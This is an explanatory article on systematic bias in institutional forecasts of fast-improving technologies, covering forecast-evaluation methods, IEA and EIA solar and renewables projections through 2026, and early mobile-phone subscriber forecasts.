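# Systematic bias in institutional forecasts of fast-improving technologies

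## What institutional forecasts are and how bias in them is measured

An institutional forecast is a number that an agency, regulator, standards body, research funder or company publishes about the future and that people then plan by, such as how much electricity a country will use in 2040, how much data its mobile phones will carry, or what it will cost to read a human genome in five years. All such forecasts miss to some degree, but for several technologies whose costs fell steeply, they kept missing in the same direction. In the best-known case, the International Energy Agency (IEA) underestimated the world's yearly solar installations for ten years, even though it kept raising its estimates (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021, *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*). This record has some new relevance because governments and AI companies now publish forecasts about AI, which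 is also improving fast.

Energy agencies have the longest record of forecasts. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published an *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1982, and the IEA has published its *World Energy Outlook* every year since 1998. Refineries and power stations take years to build and decades to pay off, so planning them requires estimates of future demand. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), federal, state and local governments, industry and trade associations all use its projections. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, put the number of users of such projections in the hundreds. Economists also calibrate their own models to the EIA's numbers (Auffhammer, 2005, *The Rationality of EIA Forecasts under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss*), so an error in the outlook can affect climate policy.

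Telecom bodies forecast subscribers and traffic. National regulators and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, need traffic forecasts to decide how much radio spectrum to set aside for mobile networks, and operators need subscriber forecasts to decide how much network to build. A looser group of research funders, laboratories and data archives plans genome sequencing. They forecast the cost of a genome to set the size of a project, and the volume of data to decide how much storage to buy. If the cost falls faster than they forecast, the same budget produces more data than the archive has room for.

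### Forecasts, projections and targets

Many of these institutions avoid the word "forecast". Strictly, a forecast is what its author expects to happen. A projection, or scenario, is a calculation of what would happen under stated assumptions, such as unchanged policy, whether or not its author thinks them likely. A target is a quantity somebody wants to reach.

The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) warns readers not to regard its scenarios as forecasts. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies firmly in place, the Stated Policies Scenario adds concrete proposals and official strategies, and the Net Zero scenario works towards a fixed goal. In 2026 the EIA renamed its central "Reference case" the "Counterfactual Baseline" and added that it "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases".

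Whether a number is a forecast, a target or a projection affects how it can fairly be scored. A forecast can be compared directly with the outcome. A missed target is evidence about effort or politics, not foresight. Projections are harder to score because part of the error may come from an assumption that nobody offered as a prediction. Ideally, one would rerun the model with the policies that governments actually adopted and score the remaining error. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) provides an example. The agency's central case assumes that tax credits expire on schedule, but Congress repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar, which contributed to projections for renewables that were too low. The review also names rapid cost declines as a cause, and the tax-credit assumption does not explain those.

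Scenarios also rest on assumptions beyond policy. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that the Current Policies Scenario assumes obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance will slow new technologies to below their recent pace. This is a judgement about the world that can be tested against outcomes. An agency can correctly say that it publishes scenarios, not forecasts, but a planner who sized a network using the central case still bears the whole error. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that users have often given projections more authority than the evidence supports. They attribute losses both to too much faith in hydrogen and carbon capture and to too little in solar panels and batteries.

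When an institution publishes several scenarios, one can also check whether the outcome fell within their range. In some years, US natural gas production exceeded even the EIA's High Oil and Gas Supply case, in which the agency assumed faster resource development.

Published forecasts can change what people build, and there is no clean way to correct for this when measuring bias. Göke and colleagues cite the argument that higher solar projections from the IEA could have encouraged more investment and so more solar. If that is right, the IEA's low projections reduced the amount of solar built, and their measured error is smaller than it would have been if they had not affected investment.

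### Simple rules for technologies that improve

Judging whether a forecast was reasonable takes some idea of how technologies usually develop, and the literature leans on a handful of very simple curves. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

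p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is the yearly rate of change, negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The rate varies a great deal. Solar modules fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013; the price of coal, after inflation, has no trend over 150 years; nuclear electricity generally became dearer. Real costs also wander off the line, and the deviations accumulate, so even a good rule does worse at long horizons.

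Wright's law, or the experience curve, goes back to a 1936 paper by the engineer Theodore Wright. It ties cost to the amount produced instead of the calendar:

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, the total made so far, and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. If cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls 10.6% a year, and the two laws give the same curve. Their predictions diverge when production speeds up or stalls. Under Wright's law, a forecaster's errors also reinforce each other, because someone who expects little to be built must expect high costs, and those high costs then seem to justify expecting little to be built.

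Nothing spreads exponentially for ever, and for quantities such as subscribers or installed capacity forecasters often use an S-curve. Its usual form is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the midpoint, the year when N reaches half of K. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024) fits one such curve to world energy use since 1860. The data cover 62% of the curve, but the ceiling is still uncertain by 14% either way, and the midpoint, 2005, by six years. The uncertainty is far greater earlier on the curve. Well before the midpoint, the formula is almost exactly K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt), so the data determine only the product K × e^(−rm). A high ceiling reached late and a low ceiling reached soon fit equally well, so the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other information.

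### What a wrong rate does over ten years

Suppose an agency forecasts that a cost, now 100, will fall by 3% a year, but it falls by 12% a year. After ten years, the forecast cost is 100 × 0.97^10, or about 74, and the actual cost is 100 × 0.88^10, or about 28. The forecast is about 2.65 times the actual cost.

| Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
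| 1 | 97 | 88 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 86 | 53 | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 74 | 28 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 54 | 8 | 7.01 | 1.95 |

After one year the gap is 10%, which the agency could easily attribute to a good year for manufacturers. Suppose it does, and each year issues a new edition, or vintage, that starts from the correct current cost and again assumes a 3% annual decline. Every vintage then has the right starting point but the wrong slope, an error that each of the standard tests of bias detects in a different way.

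### Measuring bias

Systematic bias is error that keeps the same sign across successive editions of a forecast, so that somebody could have predicted and corrected it, whereas random error falls on both sides of the outcome and tends to cancel over many forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) point out in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* that a forecaster who keeps guessing too low could improve his next forecast by adding his average past error to it, provided that neither the process nor his method changes. That condition is especially important for new technologies, because a forecaster can always argue that this time the trend will break.

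The basic measure is the log error, the natural logarithm of forecast over outcome:

e(v, h) = ln[ F(v, h) / A(v + h) ]

The log error of a forecast is e = ln(F(v, h) / A(v + h)), where F(v, h) is the forecast in vintage v for h years ahead and A(v + h) is the actual value in that year. Averaging e over all vintages at one horizon gives the mean log error, which is positive when forecasts are too high on average. Percentage errors treat the two directions differently. A forecast 2.65 times too high is off by +165% and one too low by the same factor is off by only −62%, while their log errors are +0.97 and −0.97. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that businesses which choose a forecasting method by average percentage error systematically pick methods that predict too low. The log error also has no units, as *Performance Metrics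 (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) notes, so errors in forecasts of dollars per watt and dollars per genome can be compared in one table. The meaning of the sign depends on the quantity being forecast, since a cost forecast that is too high and a deployment forecast that is too low are both pessimistic about the technology.

Bias has to be measured separately at each forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks). The EIA used to average the size of its percentage errors across editions, mixing one-year-ahead forecasts with those made many years ahead. Auffhammer objected that this hides any persistent bias at a given horizon. He found that the agency's one-year-ahead forecasts of energy intensity (energy used per dollar of output) had been too high in every year but one.

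A second test is a regression of outcomes on forecasts, which Mincer and Zarnowitz introduced. In logs it reads

ln A = a + b × ln F + u

where u is the leftover error. The forecasts are unbiased if the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, and the test takes both conditions together. A slope of 1 with an intercept other than 0 means that the forecasts miss by a constant factor. A slope above 1 means that outcomes moved more than the forecasts did. The agency in the example, scored at ten years, would show a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of −0.97.

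Forecasts can correlate closely with outcomes and still be biased. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined one set of forecasts of US consumer spending for 1953–63. The forecasts averaged $287.6 billion a year, while actual spending averaged $296.4 billion. The squared correlation between the two series was 0.995 because both rose steadily, but the average shortfall accounted for 76% of the mean squared error.

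The revision test follows the changing forecasts for one fixed date, such as the 2030 figure in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that an efficient forecaster has already used everything known so far, so only news can move the number, and news is by definition unpredictable. If R(v) is the revision between one vintage and the next, then in

R(v) = c + d × R(v − 1) + u

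both c and d should be 0. The agency in the example would cut its figure for any fixed year by 9.3% in every edition, and a reader who had noticed could have made the next cut for it. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and in 50 of them revisions tended to follow earlier revisions in the same direction. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, read a similar pattern as slow digestion of news by forecasters who dislike large, sudden changes. The habit is not universal. Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, used a related test, of final errors on revisions, for the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts. They found no sign of it, and in a few cases the staff had revised too much.

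The great convenience of Nordhaus's test is that it needs no outcome. One can run it today on forecasts for 2050.

None of these tests is foolproof. Opposite biases can cancel out. The Fed's staff overestimated growth in recessions, and Messina and colleagues warn that forecasts can look unbiased on average over good times and bad even when they are biased in both. A bias can also be deliberate. Under asymmetric loss, where errors in one direction do the forecaster more harm, the best forecast is biased in the other direction. If forecasting too high does three times as much harm per unit as forecasting too low, the best forecast is a number that the outcome will exceed three times in four. Auffhammer found errors of this kind in the EIA's forecasts of fuel prices, gas consumption, GDP and energy intensity. But his method infers from the errors what losses would make them rational, so it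 cannot establish that anyone at the agency weighed those losses. A later study, *Asymmetry and Interdependence when Evaluating U.S. Energy Information Administration Forecasts*, found biases that changed over time, which makes them harder to correct.

### Why twenty vintages are not twenty tests

Successive editions of an outlook have overlapping forecast windows, so their errors are correlated, and a run of forecasts that are all too low is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the forecasts were independent. In a series of ten-year forecasts published annually from 1990 to 2009, the 1990 and 1991 editions share nine of their ten years. A single surprise in 1995, such as a new subsidy, throws off both, along with every other edition whose window includes that year. Only two of the twenty windows can avoid overlapping. If each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, twenty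 independent forecasts will all be too low about one time in a million, but two will both be too low one time in four. Even a perfectly rational forecaster's errors can be correlated when editions are less than one forecast horizon apart, and real agencies also carry over the same model and many of the same assumptions from one edition to the next.

Analysts can widen their error margins to allow for overlapping windows, or use short horizons, where the overlap is smaller. They can also combine several target dates in one test, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes for cases with few forecasts. Adding other technologies and institutions helps most, as long as the same shock did not affect them all.

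### Kinds of evidence

Audits compare past editions of a forecast with outcomes to measure the size and direction of the errors. They are weak at identifying causes, and audits that start from famous failures will exaggerate how often forecasts fail. Inspecting the models can reveal a mechanism, such as a minimum cost built into the code, and rerunning a model without it shows how much of the error it produced. These methods do not explain why the modellers included it.

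A forecast error was avoidable only if a better forecast was possible at the time. Researchers check this with backtests, in which they give a forecasting rule only the data available at some past date and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies. The choice of technologies can bias a backtest, because those with long, tidy cost records may be the ones that succeeded.

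Surveys of specialists and laboratory experiments test whether people underestimate fast change even when they work outside a forecasting agency. However, a student extending a curve on a screen is doing a rather different task from a team revising an official outlook. Institutional studies use documents, interviews and the pattern of errors to find out why an organisation kept an assumption after it had failed. They provide the most direct evidence of motive, but they also depend most on what people wrote down or are willing to say.

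## Energy agencies' solar and wind forecasts compared with what was built

The best-known audit of an energy forecast is a chart that the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has updated for years. It compares the solar capacity that the world added each year with projections from successive editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*. (Capacity is the most power that equipment can deliver, usually measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts.) The line for actual additions climbs steeply, while each projection starts from the latest known figure and then runs almost flat.

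In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey observed that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the data but never seemed to adjust the trend after the first year. The flat projections come from the New Policies Scenario, in which governments renew current policies that would otherwise expire, so the IEA cannot have expected growth to stop because subsidies ran out.

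Koomey compared three scenarios from the 2017 and 2018 Outlooks to see what drove solar growth in the projections. In the 2017 edition, yearly installations in 2040 were almost twice as high in the New Policies Scenario as in the Current Policies Scenario, where policies lapse on their expiry dates. They roughly doubled again in a third scenario with more ambitious policies. He concluded that the Outlooks treated policy as the main driver of solar power, and perhaps the only one.

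Flat projections of annual solar additions are hard to reconcile with Wright's law. Koomey puts the historical fall in the cost of solar panels at 20–25% for each doubling of cumulative production. If the world has 500 GW of panels and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, the total grows fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings, so the cost falls by 40–49%. Under the flat projections, panels would get that much cheaper without annual sales rising. Koomey also asked why, if policy had caused the rapid growth so far, keeping the same policies would end it at once.

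Koomey put the flat line at around 100 GW a year. The world added 605 GW of solar in 2025, according to IEA figures in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). A 2018 projection of 100 GW for that year was therefore too low by a factor of six, a log error of −1.80. Additions had to grow by about 29% a year to reach 605 GW, but the scenario showed almost no growth.

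### Accurate on energy demand, far too low on solar

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the IEA's Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 for *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025) and summarised the results in a column for pv magazine. They examined both business-as-usual projections and scenarios that work towards a goal. They found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, but those of wind and especially solar power had been far too low.

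Demand is easier to forecast, though, because it moves with population and economic output. For most of those years solar was also so small that even a huge error in it barely changed the total. An accurate total can also hide regional errors that cancel. The 2004 Outlook put China's energy demand in 2010 at roughly half of what it turned out to be, a log error of about −0.69. By 2010 China had already reached the level the Outlook projected for 2030. In the rich countries of the OECD the IEA had expected too much growth, and between the 2002 and 2017 editions it cut its projection of their 2030 demand by about a quarter. So the IEA could badly misjudge fast growth in demand as well, at least in China, where demand grew fastest.

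Even the IEA's goal-driven scenarios now look low for solar. In the 2022 Net Zero scenario, yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040, and the world came within 8% of that peak in 2025. Although the scenario is not a forecast, a planner who used it as the upper end of the plausible range would have made that range much too narrow.

Lopez and colleagues have a stake in this argument because their own group projects 63,400 GW of solar in 2050, about four times the 15,500 GW in the Net Zero scenario. Part of their complaint is that the IEA's view of the future differs from theirs. They also expect the solar market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, which could itself prove too high. Their comparison of old projections with actual installations does not depend on either figure.

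### Revisions to the IEA's shorter-term forecasts

The IEA can say that its Outlooks contain scenarios rather than forecasts, but it calls the main case in its *Renewables* reports a forecast. These reports are a separate series, and each covers about the next five years. Successive reports cover some of the same years, so Nordhaus's revision test applies to them.

In May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast of that year's wind and solar growth by over 25% from the figure it had published six months earlier. Evans (2021) noted in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that the new forecast was also nearly 40% above the one from May 2020, which implies that the IEA had already raised its forecast by about 12% between May and November 2020. The earlier increase is easy to excuse, since the agency had expected the Covid-19 pandemic to hit construction hard and the damage hardly lasted beyond the first quarter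 of 2020. The IEA attributed the later one mainly to China, where more projects were going ahead without subsidies than it had expected.

The IEA's November 2020 report also included an "accelerated case" with faster growth than its main forecast. Six months later, the agency's new main forecast was higher than the accelerated case.

The next revisions were larger. In 2020 the IEA forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity between 2022 and 2026, counting hydropower and other sources along with wind and solar. It raised the forecast by 37% to 1,496 GW in 2021, and by another 28% to 1,920 GW in December 2022. The total increase was 76% (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*).

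Two pairs of revisions are far too few to estimate the regression in Nordhaus's test, and the pairs overlap in time. Still, in both pairs one upward revision followed another. Part of the last upward revision reflected new information. The IEA attributed it to high fossil-fuel prices and to policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine, which no forecaster could have been expected to include in 2020.

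Even the largest upward revision in the series was too small. According to pv magazine, the world added 800 GW of renewables in 2025, 16% more than the year before, so additions in 2024 were about 690 GW. Those two years total 1,490 GW, almost exactly what the IEA had forecast in 2021 for all five years from 2022 to 2026. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the agency now expects 733 GW for 2026. Additions from 2024 to 2026 would therefore total over 2,220 GW, not counting 2022 and 2023.

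The table compares the three *Renewables* forecasts with that minimum, so their true errors are larger than those shown. The other rows come from forecasts discussed above and from the 2025 edition of *Renewables*.

| Edition | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Energy Outlook 2018 | Solar added in 2025 | about 100 GW | 605 GW | about −1.80 |
| Renewables 2020 | Renewables added, 2022–2026 | 1,092 GW | over 2,220 GW | below −0.71 |
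| Renewables 2021 | Renewables added, 2022–2026 | 1,496 GW | over 2,220 GW | below −0.39 |
| Renewables 2022 | Renewables added, 2022–2026 | 1,920 GW | over 2,220 GW | below −0.15 |
| Renewables 2025 | Solar added in 2025 | nearly 600 GW | 605 GW | about −0.01 |

As expected, the errors shrink as the forecast date approaches the outcome. The last row barely tests forecasting skill, because the IEA published that forecast in October 2025, when most of the year was over. The three middle rows are closer to one observation than three, because they all reflect a single boom in 2024 and 2025.

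### The US record and the question of causes

The EIA's US forecasts erred in the same direction, partly because Congress kept extending tax credits. After a few extensions an observer could have guessed the next one, but the EIA left it out of its central case, which had to follow current law. The IEA had more freedom to anticipate policy, and in its May 2021 update it raised its US forecast by more than 20% because it expected Congress to extend the credits again.

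The pattern broke in 2025, when the federal government brought forward the end of the credits, restricted imports and limited permits for wind and solar projects on federal land. The IEA responded by cutting its forecast of US renewable growth up to 2030 by almost half (*Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds*). Mincer and Zarnowitz's correction does not hold after such a change in policy. Anyone who raised the EIA's projections by the amount they usually fell short would have done so just as prospects fell.

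An audit cannot establish why a forecast was wrong. If a country builds twice as much solar as an agency projected, the agency may have assumed that a subsidy would end or that panels would stay expensive, or it may have used a model that limits how fast solar can grow. Koomey recalls finding such limits on wind power in the EIA's model in the late 1990s. All three mistakes can produce the same log error. A long run of low forecasts does not identify the cause either, because an agency could repeat any of these mistakes in every edition, or it could prefer to err on the low side.

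The agencies' own explanations help, but the agencies write them after the fact and usually name several causes. In 2021, for example, the IEA cited both unsubsidised projects in China, which suggest it had been too pessimistic about costs, and expected tax credits in the United States, which are a matter of policy.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The IEA no longer always revises its forecasts upward. In *Renewables 2025*, published in October 2025, the agency forecast 4,600 GW of new renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030. That was 248 GW, or 5%, less than it had forecast in 2024 for the same period.

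Press reports could make the cut look much larger by comparing totals for different periods. OEDigital's *IEA Cuts Renewables Growth Outlook to 2030* compared the 4,600 GW with a total of 5,500 GW from the 2024 edition, a difference of 900 GW. The older total also covered 2024, when the world added about 690 GW, so most of the apparent cut was capacity already built.

Solar accounted for more than 70% of the real reduction, and China for 129 GW of the solar reduction, according to pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The Chinese government had replaced guaranteed fixed prices for new projects with competitive auctions, which reduced developers' profits. The IEA also lowered its offshore wind forecast by more than a quarter, after costs rose and developers cancelled or delayed projects in Europe, Japan and India. It raised its forecasts for the Middle East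 and North Africa by 25% and for the European Union by smaller amounts.

The IEA revised its forecasts for the same technology in opposite directions in different regions, for reasons it could name. This is closer to what we would expect from a forecaster responding to news, but one edition is not enough to show that the earlier bias has ended.

The 2026 edition, published in early November, is harder to interpret because its forecast period starts and ends a year later. *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (pv magazine, 2025) reported that the IEA expected about 3,600 GW of new solar in 2025–2030. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports the same amount for 2026–2031. The new period drops 2025, when the world added about 600 GW, and gains 2031. In the 2025 edition, the IEA expected annual additions to approach 700 GW by 2030. If the IEA expects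 a similar figure for 2031, it must have lowered its forecast for the five years that both editions cover by about 100 GW. Because both totals are rounded to the nearest 100 GW, the cut could be anything from zero to about 200 GW.

For all renewables together, the six-year total rose from 4,600 GW to about 4,770 GW. By the same calculation, the forecast for the years covered by both totals is slightly higher than before if the IEA expects less than 970 GW in 2031. Overall, the forecast has stopped rising quickly, and growth is shifting away from China.

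It is unclear how much the IEA cut its forecast for China. Kizhakedath reports a cut of 13%, or nearly 116 GW, but 116 GW is 13% of only about 890 GW. The same article puts China's expected additions at nearly 2,520 GW, and 116 GW would be under 5% of that. The IEA clearly made the cut because China's solar additions slowed. *Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (Patel, 2026) reports that China added 277 GW of solar in 2024 and 315 GW in 2025. In March 2026 it added only 9 GW, 56% less than a year earlier, and in April it added 10 GW, down 79%. Over the first nine months of the year, its additions fell by almost 55%.

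That fall has probably made at least one forecast too high. Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026* reported that S&P Global analysts expected China's solar additions to drop from about 300 GW in 2025 to about 200 GW in 2026. They correctly predicted a steep decline, but if additions for the whole year fall by 55%, the total will be about 140 GW. The year-on-year fall may be smaller in the final months, because developers rushed to finish projects in early 2025, before the rules changed, and built much less in the second half of that year.

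The IEA's forecast for 2026 also seems to have been too high. In the 2025 edition, it forecast that solar additions would slow only slightly between 2026 and 2028. It now expects additions of all renewables to fall by 11% in 2026, which would end more than twenty consecutive years of record additions.

In China, a change in how the government paid for power was enough to halve solar installations, even though panel prices had dropped by more than 60% since 2023. Policy can evidently outweigh cost over a year or two. This qualifies Koomey's objection that the IEA treated policy as almost the only thing that mattered, when falling costs ought to keep solar growing. It does not justify the older projections, which showed growth stopping everywhere at once with no change in policy.

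The *World Energy Outlook 2025* again projects flat annual solar additions. They average 540 GW a year up to 2035 in its Current Policies Scenario, a stricter case that the IEA revived that year, and 650 GW in the Stated Policies Scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030* described 540 GW as close to the record at the time, but it was 11% below actual additions in 2025.

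This time, however, the flat projection may be accurate at first. If wind and other renewables add as much capacity in 2026 as they did in 2025, the IEA's expected total of 733 GW implies about 540 GW of new solar. A reader who scaled up the projection to correct for the IEA's past errors would then be further off than one who took it at face value. Accuracy in one year is weak evidence of accuracy in 2035, and earlier flat projections failed mainly at longer horizons.

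The higher scenario averages 650 GW a year, almost the same as the 657 GW peak in the IEA's 2022 Net Zero scenario. Within three editions, the agency went from associating that pace with reaching net zero by 2050 to projecting roughly the same pace from policies that governments had already adopted or proposed.

### Panels missing from the statistics

All of these comparisons depend on accurate counts of what was built. Many developing countries import far more solar panels from China than they report installing, according to an IEA note published on 16 November 2026 and described in EcoPortal's *La AIE detecta una brecha masiva entre la importación de paneles solares* (2026). The IEA's main explanation is that households and businesses buy panels themselves, often because the grid is unreliable or does not reach them, and governments have trouble tracking systems that never connect to the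 grid. Traders also re-export some of the panels to avoid tariffs in other countries.

Africa imported about 26 GW of solar panels from China in 2025 but reported installing about 10 GW, according to IEA figures in EconoTimes' *Africa's Solar Imports Outpace Official Additions as Distributed Power Expands*. The difference since 2020 totals about 35 GW. Researchers using satellite images found over 50% more large solar plants than official records listed, but nearly 30 GW remained unexplained.

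Not all of the missing panels are in use. Some are in warehouses, and about 15% of Africa's solar imports are cells, which factories assemble into panels. African countries also exported almost 6 GW of panels in 2025, more than a third of that year's gap.

The effect on the audits is small for the world as a whole. Even if all 16 GW missing in Africa had been installed in 2025, that year's world total would rise by less than 3%. The correction would also make the old forecasts look slightly worse, since they were already too low. The almost 80 GW of off-grid systems that the IEA expects between 2026 and 2031 amount to about 2% of its solar forecast for those years.

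Other problems with the data matter about as much. For 2023, REN21, a network that reports on renewable energy, used a world total of 407.4 GW of new solar but noted that the true figure could be as high as 446 GW, because official Chinese data left unclear how to convert between the direct-current capacity of a plant's panels and the alternating-current capacity it can feed into the grid. For 2024, PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows* gave a figure 7% below the 593 GW in the column by Lopez and colleagues. The total for all renewables added in 2025 may have changed as well. The IEA had put it at 800 GW in April, but a fall of 11% to 733 GW in 2026 implies that it was about 824 GW.

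Differences of 3–10% in the count cannot explain a projection that was too low by a factor of six, but they matter for recent forecasts that came close. The IEA's forecast of nearly 600 GW for 2025 missed by about 1%, well within the uncertainty of the count, so it may have been slightly high or slightly low.

A forecast for a single region can look too high or too low depending on which installation data it is compared with. The energy think tank Ember, which tracks Chinese panel exports and models how many of the panels are installed, estimated that Africa added 12.0 GW of solar in 2025. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 4.6 GW. A forecast of 5 GW would have been 9% above the agency's figure and 58% below Ember's.

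## Telecom forecasts compared with outcomes: subscribers, traffic and radio spectrum

Telecom companies and their advisers underestimated the number of mobile phone subscribers for about twenty years, much as the IEA underestimated solar power. From the late 1990s, as attention moved to data, the industry's best-known errors were overestimates of internet traffic and, probably, of the radio spectrum that mobile networks would need.

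### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

The most famous telecom forecast was that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the country's telecom regulator, counted 109.5 million in December 2000. The forecast was too low by a factor of 122, a log error of −4.80.

The forecast's origin is uncertain. According to *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history, the cable television owner Craig McCaw found it in 1981 in figures that AT&T had filed with the FCC. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, attributes it to a study that the consulting firm McKinsey did for AT&T in 1983. If McCaw did find the number in 1981, it cannot have originated in the McKinsey study, although McKinsey may have repeated it.

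Two accounts from the 1990s attribute the forecast to AT&T alone. In the mid-1990s, Sheth and Sisodia credited it to Bell Labs, the company's research arm, while Hausman (1997) wrote that AT&T had predicted about 1 million subscribers for 1999. The McKinsey story has also changed in the retelling. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* describes the 900,000 phones as a worldwide forecast that led AT&T to leave the business. But IEEE-USA notes that AT&T's licences passed to the regional phone companies when the Bell System broke up in 1984. None of these accounts reproduces an original document. At most, they support the claim that AT&T was working with a forecast of about a million US subscribers in the early 1980s, with McKinsey's part in it unproven.

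McCaw took the forecast as a reason to buy licences, which then cost about $4.50 for each inhabitant of the area they covered. He used AT&T's data to show bankers that the licences were worth far more. In 1989 his company paid $350 per inhabitant for a rival with licences in New York and Los Angeles.

According to Time's *Shocker*, Motorola, where Marty Cooper had invented the mobile phone in 1973, forecast in 1980 that ten large US markets would have 207,399 phones in 2000. That figure could mean subscribers, sales in 2000 or all sales up to then. Time called the forecast 400 times too low, but its own figures give a factor of about 525, and they compare ten markets with the whole country. Even if the ten markets had only a tenth of the country's subscribers, the forecast was too low by a factor of 53.

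Fogarty, an FCC commissioner, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* (1981) that demand for mobile telephones had far exceeded supply, especially in large cities. The first commercial network opened in Chicago in October 1983 and was projected to have 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in its first year. Within a week it had an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 orders, according to Gregson in *Cellular licenses*.

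According to a 1999 trade article reprinted in *#TBT* (Hill, 2020), many early forecasters started from a guess that 1% or 2% of people would subscribe to cellular service, and concluded that the industry would have fewer than a million US subscribers in 1990. It passed a million in under four years, and by the end of 2000, 39% of Americans subscribed. In an S-curve forecast, this kind of error is in the ceiling, so a better estimate of the early growth rate would not have corrected it.

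Hausman's analysis of the 30 largest US markets suggests that falling prices were not the main cause of the subscriber growth that forecasters missed. A portable phone cost about $4,000 when the US networks opened, and Sheth and Sisodia reported that low-end models cost less than $100 by the mid-1990s. But Hausman estimated that a 10% price cut raised subscriptions by only about 5%. His estimates also imply that subscriptions would have grown 3.4-fold between 1989 and 1993, or about 36% a year, even if prices, incomes and population had stayed constant. Producing that growth through price alone would have required cuts of more than 90%. Some of this growth may reflect wider coverage or changes in the price of alternatives such as pagers, but much of it was probably the ordinary spread of a new habit. A forecaster who predicted prices perfectly but ignored that spread would still have predicted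 far too few subscribers.

### The forecasts of the 1990s

By the early 1990s forecasters had several years of data, but their forecasts of the mobile market were still too low. Tim Kelly, then head of operations analysis at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), compared forecasts that the trade press had published in 1991–92 with what had happened since. In *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996), he told an industry conference that forecasts had "consistently underestimated the actual market potential" for a decade.

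One firm forecast that the cellular market would grow by 15% a year, but it grew by 48.8% a year between 1991 and 1995. After four years at those rates, there were 2.8 times as many subscribers as forecast. Three consultancies expected Europe to have between 11.5 million and 20 million subscribers in 2000. It had more than 19 million by the middle of 1995 and about 290 million by the end of 2000.

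Kelly picked these examples to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how common it was. But forecasts he did not list were also too low. Arthur D. Little (1992) reported expectations that Japan would have 8 million subscribers by 2000. According to Kelly's own figures, Japan reached that number at the end of 1995. In 1993, US analysts were joking about how wrong the early forecasts had been, while themselves forecasting 25 million US subscribers by 1997. The country had passed 25 million by February 1995, according to *Telecommunications* (1995) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

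After documenting earlier underestimates, Kelly, an ITU analyst, listed five new forecasts, made in 1995, of worldwide subscribers in 2000. They ranged from Motorola's 200 million to Ericsson's 350 million, and the ITU's own was 260 million. All five implied that annual growth would slow sharply, to between 24% and 36%, but it stayed at about 50%. According to ITU's *The Global Mobile Cellular Revolution*, the world had more than 300 million subscribers by the end of 1998, so it passed the ITU's forecast two years early. ITU (2001) counted over 725 million at the start of 2001, nearly three times the ITU's forecast.

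Forecasts could be too low even a few months ahead. The White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*, written during 2000, cited experts who expected "over 600 million" subscribers worldwide by the end of that year. US forecasts had improved more. RCR Wireless's *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* reported that in 1995 the consultancy EMCI forecast 80 million US mobile users in 2000, which was 27% too low.

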